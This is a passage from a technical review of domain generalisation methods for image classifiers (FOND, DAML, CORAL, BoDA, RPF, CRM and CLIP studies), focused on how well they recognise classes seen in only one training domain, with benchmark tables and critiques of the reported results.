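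The separate effects of *a* and *b* are harder to interpret. Kaai finds that adding *b*, the weight on same-domain negatives, improves PACS accuracy by 2.1 points in both settings. But this only roughly offsets the drop from adding *a*, which lowered accuracy from 35.4% to 33.2% in the Low setting and from 17.3% to 15.4% in the High setting.

In the formula as printed, *a* has no effect on training, so the rows with and without it should agree except for random variation. They differ by 7.3 points on VLCS, 1.9 on PACS and 2.6 on OfficeHome. If the code matches the formula, the random search alone can produce differences of this size. Most of the differences in the ablation are within that range, but the jump from 51.7% to 72.1% is well outside it.

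Without VLCS, the gains are smaller and more consistent. Averaged over PACS and OfficeHome in the High setting, ERM scores 26.1%, the plain contrastive loss 28.2% and full FOND 29.9%. Contrastive regularisation may well raise scores on linked classes by two or three points when domains differ in style. In the Low setting, it raised the score on OfficeHome by 2.5 points but did not help on PACS.

### The feature plots

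Kaai and colleagues also used t-SNE to look for invariance in the features themselves. This technique places images on a flat map so that those with similar features tend to be close together. They made the maps for PACS in the High setting, with photographs, art and sketches as sources and cartoons as the target.

ERM's clusters split by domain, while FOND and ARM mix the domains more thoroughly within each class. The researchers note that, among the cartoons, FOND groups one linked class more clearly than ERM or ARM does, and that every method struggles with another class, coloured pink.

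The mixing of source domains is evidence about shared classes only. A linked class has training images from one domain, so its cluster cannot split by domain even if the features are not invariant. Evidence of transfer has to come from the target map, where the only such evidence is one visibly better group in one held-out domain.

ARM is a useful comparison because its source domains look well mixed too. Its accuracy on the linked PACS classes was 16.2%, which is 1.5 points above ERM's and well within the error. For ARM, learning features that don't depend on style for shared classes did little to help the linked ones. The thesis still presents ARM as the strongest baseline in these plots, although EQRM, which Kaai added later, scored 17.9%.

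### Inconsistencies in the record, and later work

The published accounts disagree on some details. In the preprint, ERM's accuracy on PACS in the High setting is 13.7%, a point lower than in the thesis. The other linked-class results that appear in both are the same. Using the lower figure would raise FOND's average gain only slightly, from 9.3 to 9.6 points.

The preprint's lists of linked classes also conflict with its counts. For PACS in the Low setting, the count is four but the list has five classes. For OfficeHome in the High setting, the count is 15 but the list has 26. If the OfficeHome list is correct, only 14 classes became shared between the two settings, not 25, and the High setting had 39 shared classes, not 50. The decline on OfficeHome would then have followed a much smaller change in the training data. The PACS explanation holds with either number, because if five classes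 were linked, the three that became shared must have averaged at least 48% with ERM.

Kaai and colleagues presented FOND at a NeurIPS workshop on distribution shifts in 2023 and published their journal article in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2025. As of October 2026, there appears to be no independent replication, or later comparison using the same Low and High settings. The code is public. The most informative check would be to repeat the VLCS test in the High setting with each of the five classes linked in turn. This would take fairly little compute, at 300 training runs per method.

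*Pattern classification in unseen environments* instead proposes IMDG, a method for source domains with incomplete sets of classes. IMDG synthesises the classes that a domain lacks, using knowledge from the other domains.

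## Methods for source domains with different sets of classes

FOND is one of several methods for training sets in which some classes are missing from some domains. Researchers have evaluated most of the others by average accuracy over all classes, which can hide how well they do on classes seen in only one domain. Many of these evaluations also test whether a method can reject images of classes that no source domain contains.

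### Known classes and unknown classes

In *Open Domain Generalization with Domain-Augmented Meta-Learning*, Shu, Cao and colleagues (2021) proposed open domain generalisation, a problem in which each source domain has its own set of classes. The target domain contains some of these classes and some new ones, which the model should label "unknown". The model gives that label when its highest class probability falls below a threshold.

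The experiments measure accuracy on pictures of known classes only, and the H-score, which is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on known and unknown classes. A model with 60% accuracy on known classes and 40% on unknown ones has an H-score of 48%, and a model that never rejects a picture as unknown has an H-score of zero.

The two tasks can conflict for a linked class. A network trained on horses only in photographs will probably assign low confidence to a sketched horse, so a threshold strict enough to reject a zebra may also reject the horse. Accuracy on known classes is therefore the more useful score here, although it still combines linked and shared classes.

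Shu and colleagues built three tests. They made two of them by removing classes from each source domain of PACS and OfficeHome. The third, Multi-Datasets, combines three existing collections as source domains: product photographs from Office-31, natural images from STL-10 and computer-generated images from VisDA2017. Its targets are four styles from another collection, DomainNet. In this test, some classes are missing from some source domains because the original collections lack them. The table gives the number of classes in each test, grouped by how many source domains contain them.

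| Test | Source classes in one, two and three domains | Of these, classes in the target | Unknown classes in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 3, 3 and 0 | 3, 3 and 0 | 1 |
| OfficeHome | 33, 18 and 3 | 9, 6 and 1 | 11 |
| Multi-Datasets | 43, 5 and 0 | 18, 5 and 0 | 20 |

On PACS, the linked classes are guitar, horse and house, and "person" is the unknown class. Linked classes make up at least half of the known classes in every test, and 18 of 23 in Multi-Datasets, so overall accuracy depends heavily on them.

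*Generalizable Decision Boundaries* (2023), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, focuses on rejecting unknown classes and assumes that all source domains have the same classes, so it involves no linked classes. Its method, MEDIC, simulates something like a missing pair of class and domain during training. One training step might use dogs from photographs and horses from sketches for a trial update, then measure the loss on dogs from sketches and horses from photographs. This rewards recognising a class in a style that the trial update did not include for that class. But if horses occur only in photographs, there are no horse sketches for either the trial update or the loss measurement.

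### DAML: one network per domain

Domain-augmented meta-learning, or DAML, is the method that Shu and colleagues designed for their problem. It trains a separate network for each source domain, and every network can predict any known class. Each training step takes labelled images from all the source domains and does the following for each network:

1. **Mix features.** The network extracts features from one image per domain and averages them with random weights. It averages the labels with the same weights.
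2. **Collect soft labels.** The other networks classify the images from this network's own domain. A random weighted average of their predicted probabilities becomes an extra training label.
3. **Make a trial update.** The network takes a gradient step on its own images, the mixtures and the soft labels.
4. **Test the trial update.** The updated network classifies images from the other domains and a new set of mixtures. The real update lowers this loss together with the loss from step 3.

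For a new picture, DAML averages the predictions of all the networks.

With S source domains, the mixing formula is

z_mix = Σₛ λₛ zₛ and y_mix = Σₛ λₛ yₛ

where zₛ and yₛ are the features and label of the image from domain s. The weights λₛ come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers that add up to 1. Its parameters are 0.6 for the network's own domain and 0.2 for each other domain in step 3, so with three domains the average weights are 60%, 20% and 20%. In step 4, the parameters are reversed and the network's own domain averages only 14%.

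A mixture of 60% horse photograph, 30% dog sketch and 10% guitar painting is labelled 60% horse, 30% dog and 10% guitar. The network therefore trains on examples that have both sketch-like features and a partial "horse" label, which do not occur together in the original data.

A simplified feature space shows how far mixing examples can help. Suppose one axis is style, with photographs at 0 and sketches at 1, and the other is shape, with dogs at 0 and horses at 1. The dog photographs, horse photographs and dog sketches are at three corners of a square. Every mixture of them lies within the triangle formed by those corners, while a horse sketch would be at the fourth corner, outside the triangle. Within the triangle, the share of "horse" in the mixed label equals the shape coordinate, whatever the style. A classifier that continued this pattern outside the triangle would recognise the horse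 sketch, but no training example requires it to.

The soft labels don't supply the missing class-domain pair either. The sketch network can learn about horses from photographs in step 4, but no network is trained on horses in any other style.

DAML improved both scores in all three tests. "Pooled training" is the same as ERM, and all the networks were versions of ResNet-18.

| Test | Accuracy, pooled training | Accuracy, DAML | H-score, pooled training | H-score, DAML |
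|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 55.2% | 65.5% | 44.8% | 51.9% |
| OfficeHome | 50.4% | 56.5% | 47.4% | 53.3% |
| Multi-Datasets | 41.8% | 46.6% | 46.3% | 51.7% |

DAML gained 10.3 points on the incomplete version of PACS but only 3.6 on the complete version, where every source domain contains every class. This suggests that DAML does more than improve image recognition in general.

However, only part of the gain comes from filling in missing classes. On OfficeHome, separate networks with meta-learning but no mixtures or soft labels reached 53.6%, which is more than half of full DAML's gain over pooled training. Adding the mixtures raised this to 55.9%, and adding the soft labels raised it to 56.5%.

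Shu and colleagues also plotted OfficeHome accuracy by the number of source domains containing each class. Classes found in only one domain had much lower accuracy than the others. DAML beat pooled training in nearly all the comparisons, most clearly for these classes. This is direct evidence that DAML helps them, though a substantial gap between them and the other classes remained.

### Simple alignment was competitive

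Noguchi and Shirakawa (2023), in *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization*, repeated the three tests with a wider range of methods. The best existing general methods were two alignment penalties, CORAL and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD compares whole feature distributions rather than only their covariances. They then combined CORAL with DAML's separate networks and feature mixtures, but left out its two-stage updates.

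| Method | PACS accuracy / H-score | OfficeHome accuracy / H-score | Multi-Datasets accuracy / H-score | Seconds per epoch, PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.7 / 45.6 | 53.2 / 50.1 | 45.1 / 47.0 | 6.4 |
| CORAL | 58.2 / 52.8 | 57.3 / 53.3 | 46.6 / 48.4 | 10.3 |
| MMD | 57.7 / 51.8 | 56.9 / 52.8 | 46.5 / 48.2 | 10.2 |
| CORAL, separate networks and mixtures | 68.3 / 53.9 | 57.4 / 54.0 | 46.6 / 49.4 | 17.3 |
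| DAML | 67.5 / 55.5 | 56.7 / 53.7 | 46.4 / 48.2 | 32.9 |

On OfficeHome and Multi-Datasets, plain CORAL matched DAML while using one network instead of three and about a third of the computing time per prediction. DAML was clearly better than plain CORAL on PACS, but the extended version of CORAL matched DAML there with about half the training time. All methods used default settings, so tuning could change their ranking.

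Noguchi and Shirakawa also give charts of accuracy by the number of source domains:

- **PACS:** CORAL, MMD and DAML beat the other methods on both linked and shared classes.
- **OfficeHome:** They also did best on classes from one or two domains. They did worse than ERM on classes from all three domains, but the target contains only one such class.
- **Multi-Datasets:** On shared classes, they beat every other method except MLDG. On linked classes, they had little advantage.

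The Multi-Datasets result deserves the most weight because nobody removed classes to create its missing pairs. It suggests that gains on classes removed at random may not carry over to classes that are linked in existing collections. However, the differences between domains are unusually large in this test, so the missing pairs may not fully explain the result.

As in Kaai's OfficeHome experiments, CORAL did well despite the proofs about alignment. Any two source domains in the PACS test share only one of their three classes. If the classes were equally common, perfect alignment would make the error rates on two such domains add up to at least 67%. CORAL was less accurate than ERM on the source domains (90.4% against 97.3%), but at that accuracy the error rates on two domains add up to only about 19%, so the features were evidently far from fully aligned.

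The PACS result is harder to reconcile with Kaai's, where CORAL scored below ERM on linked classes. The experiments differed in their linked classes, image augmentation and tuning, any of which could have caused the difference in results.

The choice of domain for each linked class may greatly affect accuracy. With cartoons as the PACS target, Shu and colleagues list the sources in the order sketch, photo, art, while Noguchi and Shirakawa list them alphabetically. Each set of classes is assigned to a position in the list, so guitars apparently occurred only in sketches in one experiment and only in paintings in the other, and houses the reverse. Accuracy with pooled training was 66.4% in the first experiment and 48.5% in the second. For the two target domains where the orders agree, the two studies' results differed by at most four points. Differences in training could explain part of the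 18-point gap, but one assignment of classes to domains is clearly not enough to rank methods.

The repeat also weakens the case for DAML's specific components. Noguchi and Shirakawa found that removing both the mixtures and the soft labels raised DAML's accuracy on OfficeHome from 56.7% to 57.8%, whereas the original experiments showed a loss of about three points. Removing them made almost no difference on Multi-Datasets and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on PACS.

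### BoDA: alignment by class and domain

Alignment can also compare individual class–domain pairs instead of whole domains. *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* (Yang, Wang and Katabi, 2022) introduced BoDA (balanced domain-class distribution alignment), which does this while correcting for unequal numbers of images. The goal was to recognise every class in every training domain, including pairs with few or no images.

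They measure what they call the transferability from one pair to another by the average distance between the features of images in the first pair and the mean feature of the second. A smaller distance means that the pairs are closer. Averaging over all the pairs gives three numbers:

- α is the distance between examples of the same class in different domains.
- β is the distance between different classes in the same domain.
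- γ is the distance between different classes in different domains.

A good extractor should have a low α and a high β and γ. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on two collections of digits, using five patterns of class sizes and 20 hyperparameter settings for each. The quantity (β + γ) − α correlated strongly with test accuracy, with coefficients between 0.77 and 0.95. These tests used domains seen in training, so they do not show that the measure predicts accuracy in a new domain.

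In another experiment on the digits, accuracy was 90.5% when all classes were equally common. It fell to 57.1% when the classes were unequal in the same way in both collections, and to 52.3% when the common classes in one were rare in the other. In this last case, the features of the two collections separated clearly, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the domain shortcut. The mismatch accounts for only about five points of the fall, and unequal class sizes for the rest.

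BoDA's loss resembles a contrastive loss, but it compares each image with the average features of whole pairs. For image i, with features zᵢ, class cᵢ and domain dᵢ, the loss is

ℓᵢ = −(1/(D − 1)) Σ_d log [ exp(−m·‖zᵢ − μ(d, cᵢ)‖) / Σ exp(−m·‖zᵢ − μ(d′, c′)‖) ]

D is the number of domains and μ(d, c) is the average feature of class c in domain d. The outer sum runs over the other domains, and the sum in the denominator runs over every pair except the image's own. The multiplier m corrects for the counts:

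m = (N′/Nᵢ)^ν / Nᵢ

where Nᵢ is the number of training images in the image's own pair, N′ is the number in the pair it is compared with, and ν is normally 1.

If there are 200 dog photographs and 20 dog sketches, m is 0.5 when the loss compares a sketch with the average photograph, but 0.0005 when it compares a photograph with the average sketch. Training therefore moves the sketches towards the photographs much more than it moves the photographs towards the sketches. Yang and colleagues chose this direction because an average of a few images is unreliable.

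The loss has no useful comparison for a linked class. If horses occur only in photographs, there is no average feature for horse sketches, so an implementation has to leave that term out, and the loss then has no target to pull the features of horse photographs towards. The average feature of horse photographs still appears in the denominator for other classes, so the loss keeps dog features away from horse features. FOND at least retains the comparisons between one horse photograph and another.

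### Accuracy on pairs without training images

The best versions of BoDA add a second stage, in which Yang and colleagues freeze the trained extractor and retrain the classifier head on equal numbers of images from each class. They tested ResNet-50 networks on versions of five standard datasets, four of which have missing class-domain pairs. The datasets include DomainNet, with 345 classes in six styles, and TerraIncognita, with ten classes of animals photographed at four camera-trap locations.

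| Collection | ERM, pairs with over 100 images | ERM, missing pairs | Best other method, missing pairs | Best BoDA version, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 84.6% | 32.9% | 38.0% | 43.3% |
| OfficeHome | 87.8% | 63.3% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| TerraIncognita | 85.6% | 14.4% | 20.4% | 21.7% |
| DomainNet | 66.0% | 27.6% | 30.5% | 32.2% |

BoDA did best on missing pairs in every collection, but its lead over the next method was under two percentage points in all except VLCS. The OfficeHome figures are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests three runs of about 20 test images each. BoDA would then have classified 40 of 60 correctly and ERM 38. In the other three collections, BoDA was still far less accurate on missing pairs than ERM was on well-filled ones.

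On TerraIncognita, neither stage helped with missing pairs by itself. The BoDA loss without a retrained head scored 13.7% or 14.4%, depending on the distance measure, and an ordinary network with a retrained head scored 12.9%. Using both stages gave over 21%. The pattern on VLCS was similar, though one BoDA version without retraining gained about three points over ERM. Better features may help little until the head stops relying on the old ones. That would also matter for FOND, which has no separate stage for the head.

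These tests are easier than the FOND experiments in one respect, since the network has seen other classes from the same domain. The missing pairs also need not belong to linked classes. In DomainNet, for example, a class absent from one style could still occur in the other five. The validation sets contained equal numbers of images from all pairs, so Yang and colleagues chose hyperparameters using labelled images of the missing pairs, which a developer who had them could train on.

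The BoDA paper also reports results on new domains, where the method averaged 65.5% accuracy over five collections, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 64.5% for CORAL. Combining BoDA with CORAL raised the average to 66.2%. The largest gain was on TerraIncognita, which has the most uneven class counts. These are overall accuracies, with no separate figures for linked classes.

### Staying close to the pretrained features

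A network pretrained on ImageNet may already have features that help it recognise a horse in an unfamiliar style, and training it on horse photographs can damage them. *Open Domain Generalization with a Single Network by Regularization Exploiting Pre-trained Features* (Chung, Yoo and Kwak, 2023) introduces RPF, which is designed to preserve such features with a single network.

RPF starts by freezing the pretrained extractor and training only the classifier head. This avoids the large changes to the extractor that a random head would cause. RPF then trains both parts with the classification loss and two extra terms:

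L = L_class + Σ ‖f(x) − P_c‖² + 0.1 · L_head

P_c is the prototype of class c, the average pretrained feature of all its training images. The middle term keeps each image's features f(x) close to the prototype of its class. L_head makes the head less confident when it receives the original pretrained features, which encourages it to change.

A shared class's prototype averages over several domains, so the middle term draws photographs and sketches of dogs towards the same point. If horses appear only in photographs, their prototype averages only photographs. The term then does not push the network to discard photographic style, and may even preserve it. Any benefit to a linked class comes from what the network learned about other styles in pretraining.

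| Test | Head trained first, no extra terms: accuracy / H-score | RPF: accuracy / H-score | DAML: accuracy / H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 59.2 / 53.4 | 60.9 / 56.2 | 65.5 / 51.9 |
| OfficeHome | 56.4 / 52.8 | 58.7 / 54.5 | 56.5 / 53.3 |
| Multi-Datasets | 45.1 / 46.5 | 47.1 / 49.1 | 46.6 / 51.7 |

RPF matched DAML's accuracy on OfficeHome when its head was trained first, but fell to 53.8% without that step. RPF takes 3.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 8.37 for DAML. On PACS, DAML recognised more known classes but had a lower H-score, so a single ranking of the two methods would be misleading.

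Chung and colleagues compute the H-score at the rejection threshold that gives the best result, and they understand Shu and colleagues to do the same. A developer would have to choose the threshold without seeing the target data, so these scores may be optimistic. Accuracy on known classes does not have this problem, but the published results do not separate linked from shared classes.

### Combining a known class with a known style

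*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) introduces CRM, a method that treats each image as having several attributes, such as its class and its style, and handles combinations that are absent from training. The paper makes an assumption about the data under which it follows mathematically that what the network has learned extends to these missing combinations. The other methods rely on the network to do this without such a guarantee.

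The assumption is that each attribute contributes a separate term, called an energy, to the probability of an image. For class c and domain d:

log p(x | c, d) = −E₁(x, c) − E₂(x, d) − log Z(c, d)

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If this holds, the three filled pairs in the dog-and-horse set determine the missing one:

log p(x | horse, sketch) = log p(x | horse, photo) + log p(x | dog, sketch) − log p(x | dog, photo) + constant

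CRM first trains a classifier with this additive structure to predict all the attributes together, then adjusts it for the missing combinations. In the dog-and-horse calculation, an adjustment that gave every combination equal weight would raise the probability of "horse" for a horse-shaped sketch from 8% to 90%.

Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM extrapolates to certain affine hulls of the combinations seen in training. An affine combination has weights that add up to 1 but can be negative. The horse sketch has weights of 1, 1 and −1, so it can lie in the affine hull though it is outside the triangle that DAML's mixtures cover.

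The equation also shows why shared classes are necessary. Dog photographs and dog sketches differ only in style, so combining them isolates the change of style. If the training set had only horse photographs and cow sketches, no combination of the two would isolate that change. The X-ray dataset with no shared classes has the same problem. In the PACS test of Shu and colleagues, every two source domains share a class, so the equation could be applied to every missing pair of class and domain.

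The additive assumption is strong, since it requires style to affect horses and dogs in the same way. CRM's guarantee also applies only to missing class-domain pairs in domains seen in training. If the training set contained no cartoons, for example, CRM would have no energy term for the cartoon style.

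## What vision–language pretraining changes

Most of the benchmark experiments above started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from about 400 million captioned web images, and it recognises sketches and paintings far better than ImageNet classifiers do. Broad pretraining may have taught it to ignore style for every class, or its pretraining data may have contained the horse sketches that a developer's own training set lacks.

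### Classifying a picture by its caption

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and sentences into vectors of the same length. Training uses a contrastive loss in which a picture's positive is its own caption and the negatives are the captions of other pictures in the batch. To classify a picture, the developer writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a horse", and chooses the class whose sentence is most similar to the picture:

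ŷ = argmax_c cos(v, t_c)

Here v is the picture's vector and t_c is the vector of the sentence for class c. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the developer needs no labelled images of the classes.

The captions also connect domains. If the pretraining data has both photographs and sketches of dogs, the loss pulls their features towards those of similar sentences, which encourages the features to match without comparing the pictures directly. The loss doesn't do this for horses if every picture with "horse" in its caption is a photograph.

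### Drawings in the pretraining data

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of CLIP's skill with drawings depends on training on drawings. The paper calls sketches, paintings and other pictures with flat or simplified textures "renditions", and photographs and realistic computer graphics "natural images". The team labelled 19,000 pictures from LAION-200M, a web collection of about 200 million captioned images, and trained classifiers to find the renditions in the rest. At a strict threshold, at least 7.9% of the collection, or about 16 million pictures, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet.

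They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each and tested them on benchmarks with pictures of the wrong style removed.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the natural images more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by under one point. Adding more natural images did not close the gap between models trained only on natural images and models trained on a random sample of the same size. At every size from 4 million to 57 million images, the natural-only models were about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition benchmarks. However, models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions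 to reach a given accuracy.

An earlier study removed near-copies of the test pictures from LAION-200M and found that CLIP still did well when trained on the rest. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as drawings, so CLIP had still trained on millions of them, though not on the ones in the test.

The model trained only on natural images sees every class in one broad style, so it has no shared classes to learn from. The experiment measures what happens when a style is missing for all classes, and doesn't test whether drawings of some classes would help with others. The experiment does make a public CLIP model's success with horse sketches hard to interpret, because the pretraining data probably contained many of them. This may not matter to a developer who only needs to recognise horses. But a rare defect on one type of product,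 or a disease seen on one hospital's scanner, is much less likely to appear in web images under other conditions, and pretraining would then supply no examples of that class in the missing domain.

### Four training mixtures and the same test

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on data in which they chose which classes appeared in which domains. They started with ImageNet-Captions, which pairs mostly photographs with their original web text, and added DomainNet's photographs, sketches, clipart, paintings, infographics and Quickdraw doodles of 345 classes. They used templates to write DomainNet captions such as "a sketch of a lion" or "an image of a lion".

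For the test, they chose 15 classes from different categories, including lion, pizza, saxophone and traffic light. Every model had to classify pictures of these 15 classes in one test style, with all 345 classes as possible answers. Guessing would be right 0.3% of the time. The four mixtures, with sketches as the test style, were:

- **Photographs only.** All 345 classes appear, but only as photographs.
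- **Photographs and other-class sketches.** The training set also has sketches of the 330 classes that are not in the test.
- **Several styles, no sketches.** All 345 classes appear in photographs, clipart, paintings, infographics and doodles.
- **Several styles and other-class sketches.** This adds sketches of the 330 other classes to the previous mixture.

As a reference for what the models could achieve, the researchers also added sketches of the 15 tested classes to each of the two mixtures that contained sketches of other classes, and trained on these. All the training sets had roughly the same number of images, except the photographs-only set, which was slightly smaller. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes and three training runs, with each style in turn as the test style.

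| Training mixture | Sketch | Clipart | Painting | Infographic | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% | 20.3% | 34.1% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Photographs, other classes in the test style | 19.2% | 17.1% | 31.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| The same, plus the tested pairs | 50.3% | 37.2% | 45.5% | 21.5% | 56.0% |
| Several styles, not the test style | 30.1% | 27.4% | 33.8% | 13.6% | 4.8% |
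| Several styles, other classes in the test style | 28.1% | 27.6% | 34.6% | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| The same, plus the tested pairs | 44.3% | 36.6% | 41.8% | 18.8% | 51.5% |

The first two rows are close to a direct test of transfer from shared classes. When sketches of the 330 other classes are added to the training photographs, those classes are domain-shared, while the 15 tested classes remain domain-linked to photographs. If the network learned from the 330 classes how objects change between photographs and sketches, it should recognise sketches of the other 15 better than a network trained on photographs alone. It scored 19.2% on those sketches, compared with 19.5% for the network trained on photographs alone. It also did slightly worse on clipart, paintings and infographics. On Quickdraw it did 1.2 points better, but its accuracy was still only 2%.

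This test used class–domain combinations missing from training, whereas the FOND experiments used new domains. CLIP's ordinary loss also has no term like FOND's for pairs from different domains, so stronger regularisation could still help. But because 330 of the 345 classes were shared, the result counts against the basic assumption that shared classes help.

Training on several styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, and Kempf and colleagues conclude that domain diversity is essential. The gain was large for sketches and clipart, small for infographics and absent for paintings. However, the added styles included the tested classes, so the network could have learned about drawn lions directly from clipart and paintings rather than by transfer from other classes. A further training mixture could separate these explanations by keeping the 15 tested classes in photographs only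 and including the other 330 in every style except sketches. Like Kaai's test, this would also test linked classes in a new domain.

Which styles were added also mattered. When the researchers added styles one at a time and tested on clipart, sketches and Quickdraw doodles helped most as first additions. Once sketches were included, adding doodles helped less than adding paintings or infographics, perhaps because sketches and doodles both teach the network to use outlines.

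### Whether the network treats sketches as evidence against the tested classes

The lack of a gain could mean that the network learned nothing transferable from the other classes' sketches. Alternatively, it may have learned useful features, but also the rule that a sketch always shows one of the 330 classes sketched in training. This is the same shortcut as in the dog-and-horse calculation, with more classes.

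Kempf and colleagues tested the second explanation by replacing the DomainNet training sketches with ImageNet-Sketch sketches of classes that had no counterpart among the 345 possible answers. The network could still learn to interpret sketches, but any preference for the sketched classes could no longer produce a wrong answer.

| Training mixture | Sketches of possible answers | Sketches of classes that are not answers |
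|---|---|---|
| Photographs and other-class sketches | 19.2% | 27.1% |
| Several styles and other-class sketches | 28.1% | 36.9% |

An invented example shows why the answer list matters. Suppose the outline of a lion sketch favours "lion" over "tiger" by 4 to 1, but the training set has tiger sketches and no lion sketches, which favours "tiger" by 10 to 1. The model then predicts "tiger". If the training set had no sketches of either animal, the 10 to 1 bias would disappear and the model would predict "lion", even though it had no more training on lions.

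Sketches of classes outside the answer list raised accuracy by 7.6 and 6.8 points over the corresponding mixtures without sketches. So some of what the model learned from sketches did transfer, but competition from the sketched classes had hidden it. With several styles, the model still scored 7.4 points below the one trained on the tested pairs.

The replacement sketches came from a different collection and may have covered a wider range of classes, which could explain part of the gain. A further experiment makes competition the more likely cause. The researchers trained on a mix of sketches, some from classes that were possible answers and some from classes that were not, and gradually removed those from the possible answers. Accuracy on the tested classes rose steadily, except with two of the mixtures.

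The result supports competition between classes as the explanation for Kaai's decline on OfficeHome. The experiment resembles the one Kaai proposed for future work, and it suggests that the features can improve without improving the final choice.

A developer can seldom use this solution directly, because the model usually has to recognise the shared classes too. But a developer who has images of the missing class–domain pair can remove the shared classes from CLIP's answer list to test for bias towards them, without retraining. Shortening the list makes the task easier, so the resulting accuracy should be compared with the accuracy after removing the same number of classes that the network has not seen in that domain. Lowering the shared classes' scores in sketch-like pictures might correct the bias, while somewhat reducing accuracy on those classes, but the study did not test this.

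### Other encoders, losses and datasets

Kempf and colleagues repeated the sketch and clipart experiments with other networks, losses and base datasets. The figures below are for the 15 classes in sketches and apparently come from single runs.

| Version | Photographs only | With other-class sketches added |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ResNet-50, ImageNet-Captions | 19.6% | 16.4% |
| Vision transformer as image encoder | 5.9% | 5.8% |
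| Swin transformer as image encoder | 11.3% | 10.4% |
| SigLIP loss | 19.7% | 16.4% |
| CC3M as base dataset | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| CC12M as base dataset | 48.3% | 41.7% |
| BLIP | 35.7% | 41.6% |

Only BLIP improved when sketches of other classes were added. It trains with additional losses and, unlike the CLIP models here, starts from pretrained image and text encoders, so pretraining may have made those sketches more useful. On clipart, however, the same addition lowered BLIP's accuracy from 37.1% to 35.0%.

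CC12M is a web collection of about 10 million captioned images. The researchers looked through it and found many sketches and clipart pictures, so the "photographs only" model had already seen drawings, quite possibly of the tested classes. This explains the high starting point of 48.3%. Adding sketches of the 330 other classes then lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. CC12M had partly supplied the missing combinations of class and domain, and training on a narrower set of sketches that left out the tested classes seems to have undone some of the benefit.

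With several styles in the training mixture, the CC12M models did slightly better when the other classes also appeared in the test style (51.7% against 51.2% for sketches, 48.7% against 46.1% for clipart), so partial exposure is not always harmful. These base datasets are also small compared with the hundreds of millions of images used to train public CLIP models, although Kempf and colleagues expect the findings to hold at larger sizes.

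CLIP seems to handle new combinations of objects better. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* tests CLIP on pictures of objects that never occur together in the pretraining data. How often each object occurs individually in that data predicts CLIP's accuracy well. But two objects in one picture usually keep their normal appearance, whereas going from a photograph of a horse to a sketch changes how the horse looks.

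### Captions compared with class labels

Kempf and colleagues tested whether captions help by training a ResNet-50 classifier on the same kinds of mixture, with class labels instead of text. All the models in this table were trained on several styles. The first two results columns are for training without the test style, and the last two are for training that included the 330 other classes in that style.

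| Test style | CLIP, style absent | Classifier, style absent | CLIP, other classes present | Classifier, other classes present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 30.1% | 27.4% | 28.1% | 22.2% |
| Clipart | 27.4% | 30.8% | 27.6% | 25.0% |
| Infographic | 13.6% | 14.5% | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Quickdraw | 4.8% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

The study's main text describes CLIP as consistently better, but its detailed results do not support this when the whole test style is missing. In that case, the classifier scored higher on paintings (35.7% against 33.8%) and on every style in the table except sketches, although some of these differences are within the variation between runs.

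CLIP did better when training included other classes in the test style. Across these four styles, partial exposure lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2.3 to 9.4 points and CLIP's by at most 3.1, so the classifier seems more vulnerable to the shortcut. Replacing the training sketches with sketches of classes outside the answer list raised the classifier's accuracy from 22.2% to 30.1%, and it also helped CLIP. Captions may weaken the association between style and class because the model learns a class through words that also appear elsewhere. The two kinds of model also had different training schedules, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of language.

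### Doodles and shared internal features

The Quickdraw results show most clearly that learning a style for some classes need not help a model recognise other classes in that style. The model trained on several styles and on doodles of the 330 other classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles from those 330 classes, but only 1.7% from the 15 tested classes.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. Half of them named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", which could encourage CLIP to separate doodles from other pictures. Doodles did form a separate region on a map of the image features. When the researchers trained a model with only neutral captions, such as "an image of a lion", the doodles overlapped with the other styles on the map, but accuracy on the tested classes fell from 1.7% to 0.7%. As with ARM on PACS, the domains were well mixed on the feature map, but accuracy was still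 poor where training images were missing.

The proposed explanation is that the network processes doodles separately from other styles in its earlier layers and combines the results only at the end. It can still learn to recognise doodles of dogs this way if training included them. Lions appeared in training only in other styles, so to recognise a doodle of a lion, the network would need to use the same intermediate features for doodles as for those styles.

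They looked for this inside the model with neutral captions, using two kinds of comparison:

1. They compared the intermediate features of the same classes in different styles with centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of features arrange the classes in a similar way. Quickdraw was the least similar to the other styles, and the difference was larger for the 15 tested classes.
2. For each class and style, they estimated which neurons had the most influence on the class score and which earlier neurons influenced those. This gives a small network of neurons, called a circuit. They then measured how similar the circuits for one class were across styles. The average was 0.218 for comparisons involving Quickdraw and 0.268 for the other styles.

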